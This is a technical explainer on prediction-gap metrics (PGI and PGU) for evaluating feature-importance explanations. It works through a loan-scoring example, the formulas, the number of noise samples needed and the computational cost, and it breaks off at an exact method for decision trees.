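# Prediction-gap metrics for feature-importance explanations, and the bias from correlated features

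## What does it mean to judge an explanation by changing the input?

Prediction-gap metrics test explanations of machine-learning models. The explanations they test score each input feature by its importance to one output of the model, such as the refusal of a loan. The evaluator changes the features with the highest scores, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour. The test needs little beyond the model itself, and researchers use it to rank explanation methods. A weakness is that features in real data tend to be correlated, but the test changes some of them while holding the rest fixed.

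Let f be the model and x one input, a list of feature values such as an applicant's income and savings. The prediction f(x) is a single number, such as a credit score or a probability. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers, one for each feature, meant to measure how much that feature mattered to f(x). An *explainer* is a method that produces such lists.

### One loan refusal, three explainers

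Suppose a bank scores applicants with a simple formula and refuses anyone below 70 points. With all amounts in thousands of dollars, the formula is:

score = 50 + 0.6 × income − 0.5 × loan size + 0.2 × savings

One applicant earns $52,000, asks to borrow $40,000 and has $5,000 saved. The applicant scores 62.2, and the bank refuses the loan. An applicant with average values would score 74.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Gradient | SHAP value |
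|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 52 | 50 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Loan size | 40 | 20 | −0.5 | −10.0 |
| Savings | 5 | 20 | +0.2 | −3.0 |

The simplest explainer is the gradient, the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the point x. It measures how much the score would change if one feature moved by a tiny amount. For the bank's formula, the gradients are the weights.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution. If the copies come from small random changes to the dollar amounts, LIME recovers the weights of the bank's model, because that model is linear.

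SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average prediction and adds the applicant's features one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. The SHAP values add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction (here −11.8 points). For a linear model, if we assume the features are independent, each SHAP value is the weight times the feature's value minus its average, which gives the last column of the table.

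So the gradient ranks income first and savings last, while SHAP ranks loan size first and income last. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures what a small change would do to the score, while SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to this applicant scoring below the average. The applicant's income is so close to the average that it explains almost none of that difference. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, drew much the same distinction for image classifiers. The gradient shows which change would make a picture more or less car-like, which is different from showing what in the picture is evidence of a car.

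The same split appears in real credit data. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compared explainers on HELOC, a set of 9,871 records on home-equity credit lines. The model was a logistic regression, which computes a score with a formula like the bank's and then uses a curve to convert it into a probability. The paper compared each explainer's top features with the features that have the largest weights in the model. LIME's top features matched on 91% of the places, SHAP's on about 20%, and a random list on 15%.

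Explainers still disagree on more complicated models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explainers to a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For ten of the fifteen pairs of explainers, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated on multiple defendants. Agreement was much better on images cut into patches, where the patch rankings from LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

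Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work, and 21 of them had often seen explainers differ on the same prediction. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers from different explainers were not comparable, so they looked at the top-ranked features, usually the first five to ten. Prediction-gap metrics also work on the top-ranked features. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either settled disagreements between explainers by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

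### Why there is no answer key

For most models, we can't judge an explanation by comparing it with the correct one, because nobody has it. People need explainers because a neural network with thousands of parameters doesn't come with a list of which features mattered for each applicant.

For a linear model, one could use the weights as the answer key, as the HELOC comparison did. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that the weights are the same for every applicant. Comparing explanations with the weights rewards giving everyone the same list, although the point of explaining a single decision is that the reasons may vary from person to person. In the loan example, this choice of answer key would guarantee that the gradient wins. SHAP's 20% on HELOC is therefore weak evidence that SHAP is wrong, and mostly confirms that it computes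 something other than the weights.

Another approach is to create artificial data for which the researcher knows which features determine the labels. Agarwal and colleagues describe a problem with this. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on these data may rely on C and D and still predict very well. An explanation that names C and D would then be right about the model but scored as wrong, because the labels depend on A and B. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by generating features that are independent of each other, but most real datasets have correlated features.

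Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which explanation is correct. They say every explainer builds in some choice about what a feature's absence means or what to compare the input with, and a ranking has meaning only relative to that choice. If they are right, better data would not reveal the correct explanation, because there is no single correct one.

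One way to judge an explanation is to test it on the model itself. If a feature matters to a prediction, changing the feature should change the prediction, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it does. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance. The paper also identifies 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, that compute their scores by removing features and recording the effect. The test therefore uses the same basic operation as many of the methods it evaluates.

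The test is still not neutral, because its result for the same model and applicant depends on how the input is changed. Setting the refused applicant's income to the average lowers the score by 1.2 points, while setting loan size to the average instead raises it by 10, enough for approval. By this test, SHAP's ranking is better. But if each feature is moved by $1,000 from its current value, income shifts the score by 0.6 and loan size by 0.5, so the gradient's ranking is better.

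### Faithful and plausible explanations

These tests try to measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. For example, a loan officer would find an explanation that lists income and loan size plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the model actually relied on the applicant's postcode.

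An explanation can also seem unreasonable and still be informative about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned from the message headers. A reviewer who judged explanations by whether they seemed sensible would have rejected the one that revealed this fault.

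For the same reason, agreement with human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. Evaluators of image explanations often check whether the highlighted pixels fall inside a box a person drew around the object. An explanation that correctly highlights the road scores lower on that check. Human judgement cannot establish what the model relied on, but it still matters because even a faithful explanation has little value if nobody can use it.

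### From flipped pixels to prediction gaps

Removal tests began with images. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presented a method that passes a classifier's output backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels to produce a heatmap. The paper checked these heatmaps with a procedure now known as pixel flipping. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes the test as run on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits in which nearly every pixel is close to black or white, and "flipping" a pixel meant inverting it. A good heatmap should rank highest the pixels whose inversion most damages the prediction.

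A pixel in a colour photograph has no such obvious opposite. Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs by altering whole regions in the order given by the heatmap. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked how to evaluate heatmaps objectively. On three large image collections, layer-wise relevance propagation did better than gradients and one other method. All five researchers had also worked on the paper that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, so the result deserved a check by someone else, but others could now use the procedure.

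Petsiuk and colleagues used this idea to define two curves. For *deletion*, the evaluator removes pixels from the most important to the least and plots the probability of the predicted class. A steep early fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts in favour of the explanation. For *insertion*, the evaluator adds pixels back in the same order, and a fast rise counts in its favour.

Petsiuk and colleagues also had to decide what "removing" a pixel means, and they met problems that come up again with tables of data. Blurring a small region did little, because the surrounding pixels still carried the information that the evaluator meant to remove, and a good classifier could usually fill in the missing detail from them. So for deletion they painted the pixels a constant colour instead. For insertion, a constant background can add information that was never in the picture. If the first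 pixels to return happen to form an oval, for example, the classifier may report a balloon. They started insertion from a blurred picture to reduce this effect.

*ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark that later brought this kind of test to text. It collects language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, in which human annotators have marked the snippets, called rationales, that support each answer. Its metrics cover several properties of a rationale, including how well it matches the annotators' markings. Deleting a rationale from the text, or deleting everything else, is the text counterpart of deleting or inserting pixels.

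OpenXAI, a software library released by Agarwal and colleagues in 2022, standardized this idea for tabular data. It includes seven real datasets from lending, criminal justice, medicine and other fields, along with trained models and six explainers. Two of its metrics can be computed without knowing the correct explanation. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) measures how much the prediction changes when the features that the explanation ranks highest are perturbed, and a large change is good. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) measures the change when the other features are perturbed, and a small change is good.

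### Income and loan size go together

In a table of loan applicants, people with higher incomes tend to ask for larger loans. *Correlation* measures this tendency with a number between −1 and 1. The two quantities follow a perfect straight line at both extremes, rising together at 1 and moving in opposite directions at −1. At 0 there is no straight-line relation.

The *joint distribution* gives the frequency of every combination of values, which is more information than the correlation contains. Suppose that of 100 applicants, half have high incomes and half low, and half want large loans and half small. If income had no bearing on loan size, about 25 applicants would have a low income and want a large loan. Suppose the bank's records contain only 10 of them, along with 10 high earners who want small loans, 40 high earners who want large loans and 40 low earners who want small ones. The correlation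 is then 0.6. The bank's applicants differ from a set in which income and loan size are unrelated only in how often each combination occurs, so looking at incomes alone, or at loans alone, would not reveal the difference.

Suppose an explanation ranks income first for the refused applicant. To test it, the evaluator replaces the applicant's $52,000 income with another applicant's, say $18,000, without regard to loan size, and leaves everything else unchanged. This is marginal replacement; conditional replacement would pick from the incomes of people with similar loans. The model now receives an applicant who earns $18,000 and wants to borrow $40,000, and the records contain hardly anyone like that. The bank's formula would handle this applicant like any other, but a neural network has had almost no similar examples to learn from, so its output may depend more on accidents of training than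 on the importance of income. A model that has learned to use the two features interchangeably may instead barely react, because the $40,000 loan still suggests a decent income. The measured gap can therefore be larger or smaller than it would be for people who actually apply for loans, and the evaluator can't tell which from the number alone.

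## How is a prediction gap calculated?

Swapping an applicant's income for someone else's can change it a great deal. OpenXAI's prediction gap uses a gentler change, in which the evaluator adds a small random amount to each feature under test. For one input and one explanation, the procedure that Agarwal and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the explanation.
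2. Choose a number k and take the k highest-ranked features, the top-k set.
3. Copy the input and add random noise to every feature in the top-k set, leaving the other features as they are.
4. Run the model on the copy and record how far the prediction has moved, ignoring the direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh noise (100 times in OpenXAI's benchmark) and average the results.
6. Do this for every k from 1 to the number of features, plot the average gap against k, and take the area under the curve.

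The noise follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, centred on zero. Its standard deviation s sets the typical size of the change, and about two thirds of the draws fall between −s and s.

When the gradient is the explanation for the refused applicant, income ranks first, so at k = 1 the evaluator adds noise only to income. With s = $1,000, three draws of noise might be +$400, −$1,100 and +$700. The bank's formula then gives 62.44, 61.54 and 62.62 points. These scores differ from the original 62.2 by 0.24, 0.66 and 0.42, an average of 0.44. With more draws, the average settles at 0.48. At k = 2 the evaluator adds noise to income and loan size, and at k = 3 to savings as well.

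The result is a score for one explanation of one decision. To compare explainers, Agarwal and colleagues averaged these scores over up to 1,000 test cases from each dataset.

### The formulas for PG, PGI and PGU

Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, write the prediction gap for any set S of features as:

PG(x, S) = E[ |f(x′) − f(x)| ]

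Here x′ is the copy of x with noise on the features in S, and E stands for the average over all possible draws of the noise. In practice the evaluator estimates it from a limited number of draws. The two metrics in OpenXAI differ only in the set they use:

PGI(x, k) = PG(x, top-k set)

PGU(x, k) = PG(x, all features outside the top-k set)

A high PGI and a low PGU count in the explanation's favour.

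The earlier paper *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) examined whether explanations are less accurate for some groups of people than for others. One of its measures, the similarly named "prediction gap fidelity", adds noise to the features outside the top k, so it corresponds to PGU at a single k. Despite the metric's name, a high value means that the explanation has low fidelity.

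Dai and colleagues measure the change in the model's predicted probability rather than in its final yes-or-no decision, which small noise rarely changes. For example, the refused applicant is 7.8 points short of approval, and a $1,000 change in income moves the score by 0.6. If the evaluator counted only changes from refusal to approval, every ranking would get a gap of almost zero.

### Only the ranking affects the score

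The evaluator doesn't use the attribution values after step 1. An explanation that gives income, loan size and savings the values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 gets the same PGI as one that gives them 100, 0.2 and 0.1, because both produce the same top-k sets. The second explanation wrongly implies that income is almost the only feature that matters in the bank's formula, but PGI can't detect this error.

The score also doesn't depend on the signs of the attributions. The two explanations of a loan denial discussed earlier disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the applicant. If they rank all the features in the same order, they get the same score, although the applicant would want to know which is right.

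The evaluator has to decide how to treat negative attributions when ranking features. Dai and colleagues define the top k as the k largest attributions. Read literally, that definition would put strongly negative attributions last, so loan size, with a gradient of −0.5, would rank below savings, with +0.2. Ranking by absolute value avoids this.

Other metrics use the attribution values themselves. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight metrics in a common notation. One of them, infidelity, measures how well the attributions forecast changes in the prediction. The evaluator changes the input, multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the products to get the forecast. Infidelity is the average squared error of these forecasts. For the bank's formula, the attributions 0.6, −0.5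 and 0.2 forecast every change exactly, so their infidelity is zero. Multiplying all three by ten would make the forecasts wrong but leave PGI unchanged.

### Working out the gap for a linear model

For a linear model, a short formula replaces the random draws. Such a model multiplies each feature xⱼ by a coefficient wⱼ and adds up the results, perhaps with a constant. If the evaluator adds noise zⱼ to each feature in S, everything else cancels and the change in the prediction is:

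f(x′) − f(x) = sum of wⱼzⱼ over the features j in S

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, so their weighted sum also follows a normal distribution. It has mean zero, and its variance is s² times the sum of the squared coefficients. For any normal variable with mean zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times the standard deviation. This gives:

PG(x, S) = s × √(2/π) × √(sum of wⱼ² over the features j in S)

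The last factor is the length of the coefficient vector restricted to S, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. Two features with coefficients of 3 and 2 have a joint length of about 3.61. This is less than their sum of 5 because the noise on one feature often partly offsets the noise on the other.

For f = 3a + 2b + c with s = 0.1, an explanation that ranks the features in the order a, b, c has gaps of 0.239, 0.288 and 0.299 at k = 1, 2 and 3. The table compares this ranking with three worse ones, using the plain average of the gaps over k as the overall score.

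| Ranking | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 2 | Gap at k = 3 | Mean PGI | Mean PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.239 | 0.288 | 0.299 | 0.275 | 0.086 |
| b, c, a | 0.160 | 0.178 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.164 |
| c, a, b | 0.080 | 0.252 | 0.299 | 0.210 | 0.149 |
| c, b, a | 0.080 | 0.178 | 0.299 | 0.186 | 0.176 |

Both metrics put the correct ranking first and its reverse last, but they order the two rankings in between differently. PGI rates b, c, a slightly better, while PGU rates c, a, b better. PGI and PGU therefore measure different things, even for a model this simple.

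A single score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The worst possible ranking still scores 0.186 here, and a random ranking scores 0.233 on average. OpenXAI includes random attributions as a baseline for this reason.

The formula does not contain the input x, so a given ranking gets the same score for every applicant. For the bank's model, with noise of $1,000, the gradient's ranking scores 0.58 and SHAP's ranking for the refused applicant scores 0.49. Once the features are on a common scale, the best possible ranking always orders them by the size of their coefficients. For linear models, PGI is therefore equivalent to using the answer key that Rawal and colleagues objected to, which rewards giving everyone the same ranking.

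The formula also does not account for how the features vary together. The evaluator draws the noise for each feature separately, so the gap for a and b is 0.288 whether the two are unrelated in the data or nearly identical.

### Choices that affect the score

**Absolute, signed or squared change.** If the evaluator kept the sign of each change, increases and decreases would cancel. In the three draws of income above, the signed changes are +0.24, −0.66 and +0.42, which sum to zero, although income has the largest weight in the formula. For a linear model, the signed average always approaches zero as the number of draws grows.

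Squaring the changes also prevents cancellation, and Gajewski and colleagues use squares because they allow an exact calculation for models built from decision trees. But squaring gives more weight to large changes, which can alter the order of explanations. With squared gaps, the ranking c, a, b in the table averages 0.083 and b, c, a averages 0.077, whereas b, c, a has the higher PGI.

For a linear model, doubling the standard deviation of the noise, s, doubles every gap and keeps the explanations in the same order. With other models, the order can change. Suppose the bank adds a bonus of 10 points once savings reach $10,000. The refused applicant has $5,000, and the bonus would be enough for approval. If s is $1,000, the noise almost never raises savings to the threshold, so the bonus has almost no effect on the gap. If s is $5,000, about 16% of the draws reach the threshold, and the bonus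 adds 1.6 points to the average gap for savings. Narrow noise measures how the model responds to values close to the applicant's, while wider noise also picks up its response to values further away. A feature can therefore be unimportant at one setting and important at another, even though both calculations are correct.

The width also depends on the units. Noise of 0.1 is a noticeable change to an interest rate in per cent but negligible for an income in dollars. Agarwal and colleagues rescale every feature so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and then use s = 0.1. If incomes at the bank run from $10,000 to $210,000, the noise has a standard deviation of $20,000, which is a large change for someone who earns $52,000. A single applicant with an income of $2 million would raise the noise's standard deviation to about $200,000. Gajewski and colleagues instead divide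 each feature by its standard deviation, which depends less on one extreme value than the range does.

Some features have no in-between values, such as whether an applicant owns a home. OpenXAI flips these at random with probability s × √(2/π), using the same constant as in the linear formula. At s = 0.1, noise moves a continuous feature by 0.08 on average, and flipping a 0-or-1 feature 8% of the time produces the same average change. The changes are distributed very differently, though, because home ownership stays the same in 92% of the copies and reverses in the rest.

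If the evaluator perturbs the top k features for only a single value of k, the order of those features does not affect the prediction gap. For example, the rankings a, b, c and b, a, c tie at k = 2. Using every k removes such ties and rewards an explanation for ranking important features early, because the evaluator perturbs the first feature at every k and the last feature only once.

When k equals the number of features, the evaluator adds noise to all of them, so every explanation gets the same gap and that part of the average doesn't help compare them. Averaging also shrinks the differences between explanations. At k = 1, the gap for a, b, c is three times the gap for c, b, a, but their averages differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

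"Area under the curve" can also be computed in more than one way. Gajewski and colleagues use the plain average over k. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them gives the first and last points only half the weight of the others. By that method, the ranking c, a, b scores 0.44 and b, c, a scores 0.41, which again reverses their order. The reversals are not alarming because these two rankings have similar scores, but explainers in a benchmark can have similar scores too.

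**Noise, replacement or deletion.** Adding noise to a feature leaves much of its information in place, since an income of $52,000 that changes slightly is still a middling income. Replacing the value with the average, or with another applicant's value, removes more of that information. Replacement can also reverse the result. For the refused applicant, SHAP's ranking scores better than the gradient's when values are replaced with the average. Deletion is possible where the model accepts inputs of different lengths, as many text classifiers do, but a model that takes tabular data needs a number in every column.

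*Helper Functions*, part of an online catalogue of explanation metrics from the German AI research centre DFKI, notes that this choice can significantly affect both the results and their interpretation. A published PGI score therefore means little unless the paper also reports the type and width of the noise, the scaling of the features and the range of k.

### Related metrics for images and text

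In most other removal metrics, the evaluator also changes either the features that the explanation ranks highest or all the others, and measures the effect on the prediction.

| Metric | What the evaluator changes | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | Adds noise to the top-k set | A large change in either direction |
| PGU | Adds noise outside the top-k set | A small change in either direction |
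| Deletion | Removes pixels, most important first | An early fall in the class probability |
| AOPC | Removes regions, most important first | A large average fall |
| Insertion | Restores pixels, most important first | An early rise in the class probability |
| Comprehensiveness | Deletes the selected words | A large fall |
| Sufficiency | Deletes all but the selected words | A small fall, or a rise |
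| PGI-text | Deletes the k highest-ranked words | A large change in either direction |
| PGU-text | Deletes all but the k highest-ranked words | A small change in either direction |

Deletion and AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, are nearly the same metric. Suppose a classifier gives the label "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 for a picture, and removing four regions in turn lowers this to 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deletion is the average of the remaining probabilities, 0.3, which is the area under the curve, and lower is better. AOPC is the average fall from 0.9, which is 0.6, the area between the curve and the starting level, and higher is better. The two scores always add up to the starting probability, so they rank explanations of the same picture identically if the evaluator removes the same regions in the same way for both metrics.

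According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), studies usually remove or restore every pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the image. Stopping the curve early makes the score depend only on the features that the explanation ranks highest, much like using PGI with small values of k.

Insertion is the image counterpart of PGU. DFKI notes that restoring pixels from the most important down is equivalent to deleting them from the least important up. Both procedures produce the same partial images, in opposite order, if the evaluator fills in missing pixels the same way. A good insertion score means that the highest-ranked pixels are enough for the prediction, whereas deletion tests whether the prediction depends on them.

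The difference affects which explanations score well. *Making Sense of Dependence (2022)* reports that, in a test on 1,000 photographs, sharper heatmaps improved the deletion score and coarser ones improved the insertion score. With a coarse heatmap, insertion restores parts from across the image early on, which helps the classifier recognise the object. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real image and tests the model near it, whereas insertion starts from a black image. This argument is reasonable for the first part of the deletion curve, but by the end deletion has also produced a blank image. The paper's own explainer did best on deletion, while RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, did best on insertion.

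For text, the ERASER benchmark uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let p(x) be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and let R be the words that the explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small constructed model that the two metrics can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The model has four features and gives the full input a score of 20. Deleting features 3 and 4 lowers the score by 19, and deleting 2 and 3 lowers it by 15, so comprehensiveness favours the explanation that selects 3 and 4. Keeping only features 3 and 4 lowers the score by 14, and keeping only 2 and 3 lowers it by 13, so sufficiency favours the explanation that selects 2 and 3. The features whose deletion lowers the score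 most are therefore not always the ones that best preserve it when kept alone.

Unlike PGI, these two metrics keep the direction of the change. This causes no cancellation, because deleting a given set of words has one result, with no random draws to average. Suppose a classifier gives a review an 80% probability of being positive, and deleting a word raises this to 95%, so the word was evidence against the prediction. An explanation that selects this word scores −0.15 on comprehensiveness but +0.15 on a metric based on absolute change. The signed version is the better test if an explanation is meant to list the reasons for a prediction, and the absolute version is better if it is meant to list whatever influenced the prediction.

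Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, adapted PGI itself to text. They had large language models such as GPT-4 name the most important inputs to other models, including classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. A word has no small numerical change comparable to $1,000 more income, so they took words out instead:

PGI-text(x, k) = |f(x) − f(x without the k highest-ranked words)|

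PGU-text(x, k) = |f(x) − f(the k highest-ranked words alone)|

The score is the area under the curve from k = 1 to k = 3. The calculation does not average over noise, so one run of the model is enough for each k.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The food was not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative, and an explanation ranks "not" as the most important word. PGI-text at k = 1 removes "not" and compares the original probability with the probability for "The food was good". If the second probability is 0.1, the gap is 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. PGU-text at k = 1 runs the classifier on the single word "not", which is rarely a complete review.

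Kroeger and colleagues describe the operation in one place as masking words and in another as removing them. The two can give different results because masking leaves a placeholder where the word was, while removal joins the words on either side and can produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

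## How much computation does it take?

Almost all the cost of a prediction gap comes from running the model. The evaluator runs it once for each noisy copy of an input and makes a new batch of copies for every value of k. The number of runs, or model calls, is therefore:

calls = inputs × values of k × noise samples

In OpenXAI's benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues used 100 noise samples and up to 1,000 inputs per dataset. HELOC, the home-equity dataset, has 23 features, so k runs from 1 to 23. Scoring one explainer by PGI takes 1,000 × 23 × 100 = 2.3 million model calls, and PGU takes another 2.3 million. With six explainers, a random baseline and two models, the total for HELOC is about 64 million calls.

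The evaluator can skip a few of these calculations. At k = 23, all explainers get the same PGI and a PGU of zero, and explanations with the same top-k set can share one calculation.

Checking an explanation often takes more computation than producing it. In the benchmark, LIME made 1,000 model calls per explanation and SHAP made 500, while a gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass. PGI makes 2,300 calls to score each explanation.

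For small models, this still takes little computation. OpenXAI's neural network for HELOC has two hidden layers of 100 nodes, so one call takes about 12,500 multiplications. The 2.3 million calls take 29 billion multiplications in total, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. A language model with 8 billion parameters does about as much arithmetic to process four tokens (words or pieces of words).

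### How many samples are enough?

Estimating the gap from a limited number of random draws is a Monte Carlo method. Some draws move the prediction more than average and others less, so their errors partly cancel. Quadrupling the number of draws typically only doubles the total error, which is then divided by four times as many draws, so the error of the average halves. In general, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so one more correct decimal place requires 100 times as many model calls.

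For a linear model, we can work out how large the error is. Because the change in the prediction is normally distributed around zero, its absolute value has a standard deviation of about 76% of its mean. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is then:

standard error ≈ 0.76 × gap / √(number of draws)

With 100 draws this is 7.6% of the gap, and with 10,000 draws it is 0.76%.

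An error of 7.6% can put two explanations in the wrong order. For the refused applicant, the gradient ranks income first and SHAP ranks loan size first. With noise of $1,000, the true gaps at k = 1 are 0.48 for the gradient and 0.40 for SHAP, so the gradient should score higher. If the evaluator estimates each gap from 25 separate draws, SHAP scores higher about one time in five. With 100 draws this happens about one time in 22, and with 400 about one time in 3,000. If the gaps differed by only 1%, the evaluator would need about 46,000 draws for each before the difference reached twice its standard error.

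The error is much smaller when the evaluator compares averages over a whole dataset. Averaging over 1,000 applicants, each with fresh noise, reduces a 7.6% error to about 0.24%. Using 10 draws per applicant instead of 100 would keep the error below 1% with a tenth of the model calls. So 100 draws are more than enough to compare explainers on HELOC, but they may be too few to tell which explanation of one person's refusal is better. With a fixed number of calls, testing more applicants is usually better than drawing more noise for each, although every new applicant also needs an explanation.

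More draws also can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of inputs. For a neural network on data from the Framingham Heart Study, Agarwal and colleagues reported an average PGI of 0.089 for the gradient and 0.088 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Each average had a standard error of 0.004. Nearly all of this error comes from differences between patients, so more draws would hardly reduce it. The two averages alone are too close to support a ranking. But both explainers were scored on the same patients, so an evaluator could take the difference between the two scores for each patient and calculate the standard error of those differences, which is often much smaller than the error of either average.

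OpenXAI also sets the random seed for each input to that input's position in the test set, so anyone who repeats the benchmark should get the same noise and the same scores. Repeating it doesn't make the scores more precise, because the second run has the same sampling errors as the first. The evaluator has to change the seed to see how much the noise affects the scores.

Recent papers still use small samples. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a new explainer for tabular data, computes one faithfulness metric with 100 runs, each on a subset of six features, and another with 10 samples.

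### Images and language models

The same procedure takes far too much computation for images. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel is a feature and every value of k is tested with 100 noise samples, one photograph takes about 5 million calls to the model, more than twice as many as for 1,000 loan applicants. Image models are also much larger, so each call takes more computation.

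Evaluators therefore test only a few values of k, and most replace pixels with a fixed value, which needs no repeated draws. For example, *DEX-AR* (2026) uses a deletion test to evaluate explanations of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The test replaces 0% to 90% of the pixels with the dataset's average pixel value, in steps of ten percentage points, so it needs only the original picture and nine altered versions.

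Random draws add to the cost of image tests too. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, propose a metric that removes a random part of the highest-ranked pixels and averages over several draws. Scoring one explainer on 2,000 small images of 64 by 64 pixels took them about 550 seconds. Cutting the number of draws to 10 reduced this to about 180 seconds, and they report that the results remained robust. (Retraining the model for each explainer, another way to test explanations, took about 2,900 seconds for the training alone.)

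With text, the amount of computation depends on how many deletions the metric requires. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six metrics by how many times each runs the model. Its versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens, so each needs five altered texts regardless of the text's length. Metrics that correlate importance with the model's output need one altered text per token. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which needed less computation, were also better at telling real explanations from random ones. Chan and colleagues point out that a fast metric could even check individual explanations while a system is in use.

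The difference between five calls and several hundred matters for large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports times for several explainers on film reviews, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A gradient explainer took 0.63 seconds per review, while two explainers that repeatedly replace tokens and rerun the model took 17.5 and 45.2 seconds. These are times for producing explanations, but a removal metric repeats much the same operation to score them.

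In that comparison, the fastest explainer that uses only the model's attention weights took 0.31 seconds. A single run provides those weights, so 0.31 seconds is a rough estimate of the time for one run. At that rate, a metric that deletes 200 tokens one after another takes about a minute per review, or 17 hours for 1,000 reviews. A metric with five deletions, plus one run on the original text, takes about half an hour for the same 1,000 reviews.

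Another way to save calls is to remove larger pieces. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes whole sentences from the prompt, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the probability of the model's answer after each step. The paper applies this test to 500 examples with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing sentences rather than words reduces the number of steps for a 600-word prompt with 20 sentences from 600 to 20, but the score can't show whether an explanation picked out the right word within a sentence.

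Comparing scores between models can take far more computation than calculating the scores. The highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could reach differ from one model to another, so *Normalized AOPC* (2024) rescales each score by those limits. To find them, the paper uses beam search, which keeps only the B most promising partial rankings at each stage and takes on the order of B × N² steps for N features. For a text of 200 tokens and B = 5, that is about 200,000 steps. Most of the paper's datasets needed only B = 5, but one needed B = 1,000, which raises the figure to about 40 million for a text of the same length. The paper describes this as prohibitively slow for some datasets. Rescaling did not change the order of explainers within a single model, so an evaluator who compares explainers on one model can probably skip it.

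### An exact calculation for decision trees

For a linear model, a formula gives the gap, so the evaluator needs no random draws. Gajewski and colleagues found an exact method for tree ensembles, another common type of model. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees.

The absolute value in the prediction gap makes it difficult to calculate exactly for an ensemble of trees. For a single tree, the evaluator can multiply the probability of reaching each leaf by the size of the resulting change and add up the products. In an ensemble, changes in different trees can offset each other, so the absolute value of the total depends on which leaves the input reaches in all the trees at once. With 40 trees of 16 leaves each, there are up to 16⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

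Gajewski and colleagues avoid this by squaring the change:

PG²(x, S) = E[ (f(x′) − f(x))² ]

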